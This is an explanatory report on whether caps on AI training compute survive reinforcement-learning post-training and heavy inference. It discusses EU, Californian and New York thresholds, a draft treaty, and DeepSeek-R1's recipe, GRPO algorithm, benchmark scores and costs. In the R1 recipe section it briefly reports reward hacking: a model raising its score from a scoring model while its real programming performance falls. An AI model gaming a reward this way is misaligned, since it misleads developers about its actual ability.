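# Reinforcement-learning post-training and inference compute as routes around caps on AI training

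## What a training cap counts and what it leaves out

A training cap forbids AI training runs above a stated amount of computation, or allows them only with an authority's approval. Proposals for international agreements on AI usually rely on such a cap, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York also use training computation to decide which models bring extra duties for their developers. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Training a large model takes so many of them that people write the totals as powers of ten and call a factor of ten an "order of magnitude".

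Since late 2024, much of the new ability in AI models has come from a shorter stage of reinforcement learning after the long first stage of training, and from using more computation each time someone uses the model. OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were early examples. Whether a cap on training still works depends on which of these computations it counts.

### One model, from pretraining to use

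Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training, recalculated R1's training compute from details that DeepSeek published. R1 was built from another model, DeepSeek-V3, whose training began with pretraining, usually the largest stage. In pretraining, a model processes a large amount of text, predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions are slightly better.

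Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per token for each weight the model uses, with two to run the model forwards and make the prediction, and four to work backwards and find how each weight should change. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 55 days and produced a base model, which is a model that has been pretrained but not trained any further.

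Post-training is all training after pre-training that changes the weights. One common kind is fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. When those examples are the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one, the technique is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or code with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, called rollouts. The program scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For the main reinforcement-learning phase behind R1, Epoch AI assumed 64 rollouts on each of 1,024 questions, repeated about 8,000 times, with an average rollout of 4,000 tokens.

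The reinforcement-learning loop alternates between generating rollouts, which changes no weights and is the same operation as answering a customer, and updating the weights, which is training in the narrow sense. By Epoch AI's accounting, each rollout token takes 8 FLOP per active weight, half of it to generate the token. So about half the FLOP in this phase of R1's training did not change the weights. The whole phase took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of the pretraining total, if Epoch AI guessed the number of questions per round correctly.

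Inference compute is the computation spent running a model, as opposed to changing its weights. With older chatbots, using more of it did little to improve the answers. R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which their developers trained to write out a long chain of working before answering, and these models give better answers with more inference compute. The amounts are small compared with training. Epoch AI's figures imply that R1 uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP on an answer of 8,000 tokens, so nearly three billion such answers would match the pretraining of V3. Even a million attempts at one hard question would use only about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the lowest training threshold proposed by anyone discussed below.

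Researchers usually compare improvements made at different stages by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a method lifts a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the level of one pretrained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is five.

### Why regulators count training FLOP

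A regulator would like to limit what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty to stop anyone building superintelligent AI. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that such AI, built with present methods, would probably lead to human extinction. They would prefer to set the treaty's limits by what a trained system can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as the available proxy.

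One advantage of the proxy is that a developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run before it starts, using the size of the model and the amount of data, as in the multiplication above. The European Commission makes much the same practical case in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), saying that training compute combines a model's size and its number of training examples into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission still calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures nobody thought to test for, while a limit on computation takes effect before a dangerous model exists.

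A large training run is also expensive and hard to hide. V3 was considered cheap for its quality, yet training it took 2,048 specialised chips for nearly two months. Inspectors can look for chips concentrated in this way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes an earlier period when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations, and regulation was designed around them.

Training compute also tracked ability fairly well for years. The compute used to train the top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and larger runs generally produced better models over that period. But the match was never exact. Meta's Llama 3 70B used around twice the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 and does significantly worse on benchmarks, which Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek's better design. Scher and colleagues cite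 a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Any fixed cap therefore permits stronger models over time, even if nobody invents a new kind of training. This problem predates reasoning models, and the usual answer is to revise the cap from time to time.

### The thresholds now in force or on paper

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, according to the text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York adopted the same figure when the governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The threshold in MIRI's draft is far lower than all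 three.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence above it | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force since August 2024; these duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for firms with revenue above $500 million | Enacted September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
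| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California, with faster incident reporting | Final version signed March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI team's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP for any run; 10²³ for post-training existing models; 10²² for monitoring | Ban above the first two; prior approval and monitoring above the third | Proposal, 2025 |

Only the last row is a training cap in the strict sense. Europe and California let a company train a model of any size, provided that it does the required paperwork and testing. A US federal executive order, since revoked, also set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent safety audits on top of duties like California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

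V3's pretraining used more than three times the compute limit in the draft treaty, a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. They set the treaty's limit below the frontier as a buffer against yearly gains in efficiency.

### Four things a rule can limit

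A rule can limit pretraining FLOP, all training FLOP, the chips a party holds, or computation in use. Writers often switch between these, and many disagreements about whether "compute caps" still work arise because people have different limits in mind.

On paper, the rules in the table set limits or triggers on all training FLOP, not only on pretraining, the largest single computation. California's law counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the same method of counting in New York. The draft treaty's definition of a training run also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play.

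Counting reinforcement learning toward a training cap can make little practical difference. If a reinforcement-learning stage adds a fifth to a pretraining run, counting it raises the total from about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴. Both V3 and R1 therefore fall below a threshold of 10²⁵, although R1 is much better at reasoning. A developer whose pretraining run stays modestly below the threshold can add reinforcement learning without crossing it. A cap on all training FLOP then works much like a cap on pretraining, because only pretraining is large enough to reach it. How long that stays true depends on how large reinforcement-learning stages become.

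Limits on chips restrict how fast a party could compute, while a training cap restricts the total computation used on one model. The two measures are easy to confuse because FLOP is a quantity and FLOPS, or FLOP per second, is a speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for the capacity of a cluster. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert hardware into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, or H100-equivalents. The draft treaty puts an H100's speed at 989 trillion operations per second in the common 16-bit format, so 10²⁰ FLOP per second is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The draft sets a much lower threshold, requiring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility.

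Unlike the FLOP limits, a chip limit restricts pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference alike, since all three run on the same hardware. It therefore also affects permitted uses, because the chips that could train a forbidden model also serve permitted ones to millions of customers. Scher and colleagues want to let that service continue, so their inspectors would have to distinguish it from forbidden training. One method they mention is to connect chips with low-bandwidth cables, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does.

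Inference is the least regulated of the four kinds of computation. Ansari reviewed the European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of them places obligations on inference. Scher and colleagues also leave it largely unrestricted, because they think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were capable enough for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They add that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also need controls on inference, and these would have to be more invasive.

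### Breakout time and the counting of chips

An agreement also has to allow for a party deciding to break it. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Analysts estimate it largely from the number and speed of the state's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. In AI, breakout time is the time a party would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent.

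Chips replaced centrifuges in this reasoning because the calculation is simple. The time needed to train the forbidden model is the FLOP it requires divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each, and the share of that speed the operator achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues apply this formula to their 16-chip allowance and find that 16 H100s, running in a faster 8-bit format at half their rated speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. So a hobbyist could reach the monitored range on unregistered hardware, but would find the prohibited range impractical.

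Chips are also the input that outsiders have the best chance of counting. Nobody has a comparable way of counting skill or unpublished methods. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. Below 100 chips, they expect finding one to be quite difficult.

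Even for the compute it is meant to count, the method can be far off if the share of rated speed is unknown. DeepSeek's cluster achieved about 23 percent of its theoretical maximum speed during V3's pretraining. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and days would have calculated a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than four times what the run used and above the European threshold, though the run itself was below it.

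The larger difficulty is with the first number in the sum, the FLOP needed. Analysts have usually estimated it from the training runs of earlier models, assuming that a given level of ability requires a certain amount of training compute and that this amount changes slowly enough to plan around. But reinforcement learning after pretraining and longer reasoning at inference can both bring a smaller base model to that level. If a model can improve greatly outside pretraining, it is unclear what a cap on pretraining still limits.

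## Three positions on whether training caps still work

Writers on AI governance take three main positions on whether training caps still work. The first is that developers can now get around them. The second is that training compute still limits what a model can do, whatever its developer adds afterwards. The third is that caps can work if governments redraw them to cover post-training and chips. Few people hold any of these positions without reservations. Toby Ord, whose essay many later writers answer or build on, has supplied arguments for two of them.

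### Developers can get around the caps

Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made his case in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which the research organisation Forethought published in February 2025. OpenAI had announced o1 five months earlier, with charts showing that its score on a mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute. Shortly afterwards, journalists reported that leading companies had made only modest gains by pretraining models much larger than GPT-4, possibly because they were running out of good text. Ord thought developers might therefore put most of their additional compute into inference. He argued that the effect on governance would depend on whether the inference happened during deployment, when people use a finished model, or during training, inside the developer's laboratory.

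His argument about deployment goes roughly as follows:

1. Thresholds are useful because training compute picks out the few models that might be dangerous, so regulators can leave the rest alone.
2. Extra inference compute improves a model's answers without adding anything to its training compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times more inference is worth about as much as five times more pretraining.
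3. A model below a threshold can therefore perform like a model above it. With 10,000 times more inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷.
4. Nobody has to pay for this on every question. A user could spend 100,000 times the normal amount on a handful of important tasks and leave the rest alone.

The numbers in the third step follow from the second, since four fivefold gains multiply to 625, which takes 10²⁴ to about 6 × 10²⁶, close to Ord's figure. A model trained at exactly the limit in the MIRI draft would then perform like one trained well above California's threshold.

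Ord saw two further problems. Companies can spread inference over many sites, while large training runs work best in one place, so governments would learn less by watching the biggest data centres. It is also hard to repair a threshold by adding inference to the total, because present rules are meant "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a total that included inference would depend on what each user did with the model.

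He did not think all the effects were bad. If a developer gets high performance by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A state that evaded a cap this way would have a capable system but could not run it widely at first. Ord also accepted that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference does not help. He expected developers to keep raising these plateaus, and noted that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

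Inference during training has more mixed effects. A developer could have a reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and programs, keep those that pass a check, and add them to the next model's pretraining data. This would let pretraining grow again, which would, if anything, help a rule based on training compute.

The other possibility is a loop in which the developer lets a model think at length to improve its answers, then trains a new model to give the improved answers immediately. The new model can be the same size but starts from a higher level. Thinking at length improves its answers again, and the developer repeats the process. Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It played against itself, searching through many possible moves and replies before each turn, and DeepMind trained its neural network to predict which moves the search would choose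 and who would win. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network with search had a rating of 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional player.

Many of the things people want from a language model have no test as clear as who won a game of Go. Ord said it was not at all clear that the loop would work for language models. It might stall early, need a bigger model at each step, or take years of engineering. If it did work, the compute would count as training under the European Act and would cross the threshold, but the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the market. A laboratory could make its models much more capable in private before then. A treaty that bans the training run itself does not have this gap. The loop would escape such a treaty only if it used little enough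 compute to stay under the cap, or if inspectors mistook the data generation for ordinary use.

Ord later softened his conclusion. The February abstract said that scaling inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". The abstract of the revised edition, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in October, says only that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on those thresholds. A section about "breaking" the strategy became one about complicating it. Ord kept the example of the 10²⁴ model but added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, since heavily trained models benefit from inference too and the most capable ones will probably still use a lot of compute. He also noted that nobody had yet seen a laboratory make the loop work for language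 models, which "should give pause".

Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at the French institute Inria, takes a harder line in *The Inference Gap*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper identifies three gaps in current rules. Developers can train below a threshold and reach the frontier with extra inference. Safety tests that use a fixed amount of inference are a poor guide to how a model behaves when it later gets more. Auditors often cannot read a closed model's reasoning, and the reasoning they can read may not reflect what produced the answer.

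Only the first of these gaps matters for a training cap. The evidence offered for it is R1, which matched o1's reported performance although its training stayed below the European threshold. That does not show how much inference contributed, because R1 also had an efficient base model and a round of reinforcement learning. Caparelli Piochi adds that AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one task, make all three gaps worse, and that total inference can far exceed training compute. That may be true across all of a model's users, but the several hundred answers in one task would still use only a tiny fraction of R1's training compute.

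Using far more inference than usual is one of four ways to stay under a training-compute threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The others are heavy fine-tuning; reusing an existing model to train a new one, as in distillation; and expanding a trained model with new parts and training only those. They want to close these loopholes and keep the thresholds. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but are not enough on their own.

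### Training compute still sets the limit

The fullest case for this position comes from Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote it as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme. One of the authors of MIRI's draft treaty mentored the project, though the conclusions are Ruiloba Portilla's own and MIRI does not necessarily share them. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, started from a suspicion that Ord's argument "doesn't work like that" and checked it against public benchmark results. Put as premises, the case is:

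1. A model's score rises with inference compute only up to a point. After that, extra tokens add nothing.
2. At any given amount of inference, models trained with more compute score higher.
3. Post-training and long reasoning draw out and multiply what the base model already has, so a weak base gives them less to work with.
4. A cap on training therefore also limits what a developer can achieve by adding inference.

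Ruiloba Portilla's summary is that "total capabilities are still bounded by training compute". The plateaus appeared in every half-year of model releases with enough data to examine.

The third premise has support even from people who worry about loopholes. Pistillo and Villalobos write that fine-tuning usually does not add much to a model's general capabilities and "merely modulates them". But the research they cite predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and GovAI, make a better argument in *Position*. They study what they call non-model gains, improvements that do not come from a better base model, and expect elaborate systems of agents and tools to gain more when the base model is already very competent. Ruiloba Portilla saw something similar in two OpenAI models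 released on the same day. The larger model generally gained more from each extra token on the harder benchmarks, though the smaller one gained more on some easier ones.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that a developer can use a tenth of the training compute if it uses about 25 times more inference, which is the same rate as Ord's rule of thumb. They differ on how far a developer can continue this trade. Ord's example needs the rate to hold while inference grows 10,000-fold, and Ruiloba Portilla thinks most models plateau sooner. Even so, Ruiloba Portilla claims only that the results "slightly undermine" Ord's example.

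The argument proves less for a treaty than for a reporting law. A law that decides which companies must write safety reports only needs training compute to rank models roughly correctly, and the second premise is enough for that. A treaty against superintelligence has to keep every model below some level of danger. Negotiators would have to know that the best model anyone can make with 10²⁴ FLOP, given as much inference as it can use, is still safe, which doesn't follow from knowing that a model trained with 10²⁶ will always beat it.

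That upper limit may also be rising. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they can use more tokens before their scores peak. But newer models have often had more training compute, and there were too few results to separate the two effects, so the data cannot show whether the limit is rising for models that stay under a cap. The analysis also leaves out a common way to use inference, producing many answers and keeping the best.

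Ruiloba Portilla partly concedes the argument about Ord's loop, calling the evidence "more circumstantial but harder to dismiss". Developers increasingly build models that are smaller, and trained on more text, than they would if they wanted the best result for the least training compute. That makes each answer cheaper, which is what someone generating huge amounts of training data would want. The price of reaching a given standard on one well-known set of benchmarks is falling by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Some of the saving comes from better chips, so the FLOP needed to generate the data is probably falling more slowly than the price. Outsiders cannot tell from public data whether any laboratory is running the loop.

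People who want broader rules accept some of this. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that base models might "remain the primary constraint on performance". They reply that rules on models remain relevant, and that governments should add other rules because each further restriction on models may achieve less as gains from other sources grow.

A more practical difficulty is that a cap agreed now would apply only to future base models. Dozens of models above the MIRI draft's limit already exist, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. If post-training and inference multiply a base model's capabilities, those models are strong starting points for getting around the cap.

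### Caps can work if governments redraw them

Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty partly around this difficulty. They think it is too late to stop people from using weights that are already public, but feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily, so they set the limit for post-training an existing model ten times lower than the limit for a new training run. Epoch AI estimates that the main reinforcement-learning phase behind R1 used about six times the compute the draft would allow for an existing model.

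The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft, Scher (2025) compared present policy to driving towards a cliff in fog. On this view, waiting until the numbers are better understood is a mistake, because a limit that is too loose could lead to catastrophe, which is far worse than losing some useful AI to a limit that is too strict.

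The rules on chips exist because a limit on FLOP means little unless other countries can check it. Gathering the chips in declared facilities lets inspectors check compliance. It also makes the chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, which Scher and colleagues hope would deter violations. They considered a stricter option in which governments would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and accepted a shorter warning time before a breakout.

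The draft also bans some research, a measure Scher and colleagues expect to be unpopular. Scher explains that progress comes from both compute and better methods: "If you only banned one of these, the other would continue." If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in a little over four years a developer could do what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP with 10²², which is small enough to escape monitoring. The group also worries about a sudden advance. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at once. Scher and colleagues say future advances would put the agreement at risk if, for example, they made much better use of inference or fine-tuning, and they warn that there might be little notice.

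The draft agreement reflects much of Ord's worry and proposes controlling more of the inputs, and doing it early. Timing matters because it permits inference only while nobody has trained a dangerous model. The draft also considers the objection that its plan depends too much on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. It cites OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that this is changing, and concludes that the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon but might not be if they waited.

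Two milder proposals would redraw the cap. Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of heavy inference. He thinks this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. Both ideas were meant for domestic laws, where a regulator can ask a company for its records, and a rival state has more reason than a company to hide such records.

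### The questions that divide them

Four factual questions account for most of the disagreement. One is how much compute reinforcement learning needs, and whether that amount will stay small. The training that teaches a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). If that remains true at the frontier, any cap loose enough to allow a good base model will also allow the step that turns it into a reasoning model, which would strengthen Ord's original case. If each further gain instead takes far more reinforcement learning than the last, that stage will grow until it is as large as pretraining, as it reportedly did for xAI's Grok 4. A cap on all training compute would then restrict it, which would favor the MIRI approach.

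Ord and Ruiloba Portilla accept much the same exchange rate between training and inference, so how far inference can replace training depends on where its returns plateau and whether those plateaus are moving. It also depends on the task. Ord expects inference to help most where answers are easy to check and where people need a long time to finish. Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics questions with checkable answers, which should be fairly favourable to inference, yet returns flattened even there. But most of these questions are short, so a plateau on them is weak evidence about the tasks most relevant to a treaty, such as automating AI research, which take people weeks or months.

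Redrawn caps also have to be enforceable. Inspectors can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of work on the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because much of it is inference. It also passes fewer updates between chips than pretraining does, so it might not be stopped by limits on the connections between chips, one of the methods Scher and colleagues propose. Scher asked whether such limits would still work if distributed training methods improved. He described research on checking how chips are used as early-stage, and thought that verifying a research ban was one of the plan's weak points.

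How long a breakout would take depends on whether a country that decided to break an agreement would be short of chips or of know-how. If chips are the constraint, counting them gives a reasonable estimate. If know-how is the constraint, the time depends on how much of it is already public. A country with a downloaded base model and a published training recipe might need far fewer chips than past training runs suggest, in which case the usual estimates would be too long. If the next gains depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, stopping frontier research would slow a cheating country as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which is why they think a ban on it could be enforced.

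## What DeepSeek-R1 gained from reinforcement learning, and at what cost

R1 is still the best-documented case of what a developer can gain from reinforcement learning and what it costs. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, and that September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, with a supplement that describes the training settings, the cost and several failed attempts. The team added technical detail after reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The chip-hours and scores are still DeepSeek's own figures.

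### The recipe

DeepSeek made two models from V3-Base, V3's pretrained base model. R1-Zero tested reinforcement learning alone, and R1 was the product. At the time, developers usually fine-tuned a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped this step for R1-Zero because they suspected human examples would limit the model to human ways of reasoning. A short template told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but not how to reason.

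The training problems all had answers that a program could check. About 26,000 were in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science (all multiple-choice) and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. On IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, it scored 46.6 percent, against 58.6 for V3-Base. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base to make R1, and used R1-Zero as a source of training data:

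1. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions several times each. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable answers, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style.
2. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these answers.
3. The resulting model went through reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
4. That model then answered many more questions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on all of them.
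5. A last stage of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, produced R1. Its final 400 steps included everyday requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek kept that final part short because a model can learn to raise its score from the scoring model without improving. In one test the score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The reinforcement learning used for R1 works best where a program can check the answer, and DeepSeek says extending it to tasks without a reliable check is an open problem.

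### One step of the algorithm

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the model in training, and "group relative" means that the algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question.

In one step of R1-Zero's training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in all. Each attempt earned an accuracy reward if its final answer was right and an equally weighted format reward if it put its reasoning and answer in the right places. The algorithm then calculated each attempt's advantage by taking its total reward, subtracting the average reward for the 16 attempts at the same question, and dividing the result by the standard deviation of those 16 rewards.

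Suppose a group has four attempts instead of 16, and the accuracy and format rewards are each either 1 or 0. Attempt A is right and follows the format, so it scores 2. Attempts B and C follow the format but are wrong, so they score 1 each. Attempt D is wrong and doesn't follow the format, so it scores 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so A has an advantage of 1.41, B and C have an advantage of 0, and D has an advantage of −1.41.

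The algorithm now adjusts the weights to make A more likely and D less likely. It multiplies each attempt's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and changes the weights to increase the average of these products. Before any change, every ratio is 1 and the average is zero. If a change makes A 10 percent more likely and D 10 percent less likely, the average rises to (1.1 × 1.41 − 0.9 × 1.41) ÷ 4, or about 0.07. The formula also limits how much a large change in one attempt's probability can raise the average. It subtracts a small penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

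The training procedure doesn't directly reward long reasoning, but R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, presumably because attempts that included checking and backtracking were more often right. The count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in its answers rose five- to sevenfold.

GRPO also uses less memory and computation than Proximal Policy Optimization, the method many developers had used before. The older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

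The procedure needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, because if all 16 attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When training began, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. If each attempt at a question had that chance of success, 16 independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 93 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance per attempt, they would do so 15 percent of the time.

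DeepSeek's early failures support Ruiloba Portilla's premise that a weak base model gives post-training less to work with. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. Epoch AI likewise concluded that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a good, cheap and fast base model.

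### Scores before and after

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares four versions of the model. In this table, V3 is the ordinary chatbot DeepSeek made from V3-Base. The scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
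| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | not given | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | not given | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | not given | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | not given | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
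| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The AIME figure for V3-Base comes from the start of R1-Zero's training. V3 had already learned some reasoning from a model in the R1 series, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The difference between V3 and R1 therefore understates what reinforcement learning added.

The gains were largest in mathematics and programming contests, where answers are easy to check. On AIME, R1-Zero scored twice the human competitors' average of 37.8 percent, and R1 roughly matched o1, which scored 79.2 percent. R1 improved much less at fixing real software bugs. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on this task because the tests take a long time to run.

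A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. DeepSeek removed texts that overlapped with the tests but admits that this would miss paraphrased questions. The 2025 AIME is a better check because its problems came out after R1's training. R1 solved 75 percent of them, compared with 80 percent for o1 and about 22 percent for V3, so most of R1's gain over V3 seems to be real.

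Some of the improvement appears only when the model uses more inference compute. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8 percent, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens. Extra inference alone did not close the gap. GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. Reinforcement learning had taught R1 to use the extra tokens.

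The intermediate versions of R1 show that a developer can get most of this gain by fine-tuning on existing examples. V3-Base scored 59.0 percent on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on only a few thousand rewritten answers, and 78.1 percent after fine-tuning on the full 800,000 examples. The last stage of reinforcement learning added less than two points. That stage did more for everyday requests and for programming contests, where the Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029.

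The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Three passes through them would take roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. Finding good reasoning through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took far more compute than copying the results into another model.

### The price in chips and dollars

DeepSeek's bill covers three items, which it priced at $2 for each hour of renting an H800 chip.

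| Item | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for fine-tuning | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some reports, including HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train*, give 648 chips instead of 512. The error probably comes from dropping the asterisk in "64*8", which is how the supplement writes the number. The correct figure is 512, because 512 chips running for 198 hours make 101,376 chip-hours, which matches the bill. With 648 chips, the overall total would have been about 185,000 chip-hours and $370,000. CTV News and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both give 512.

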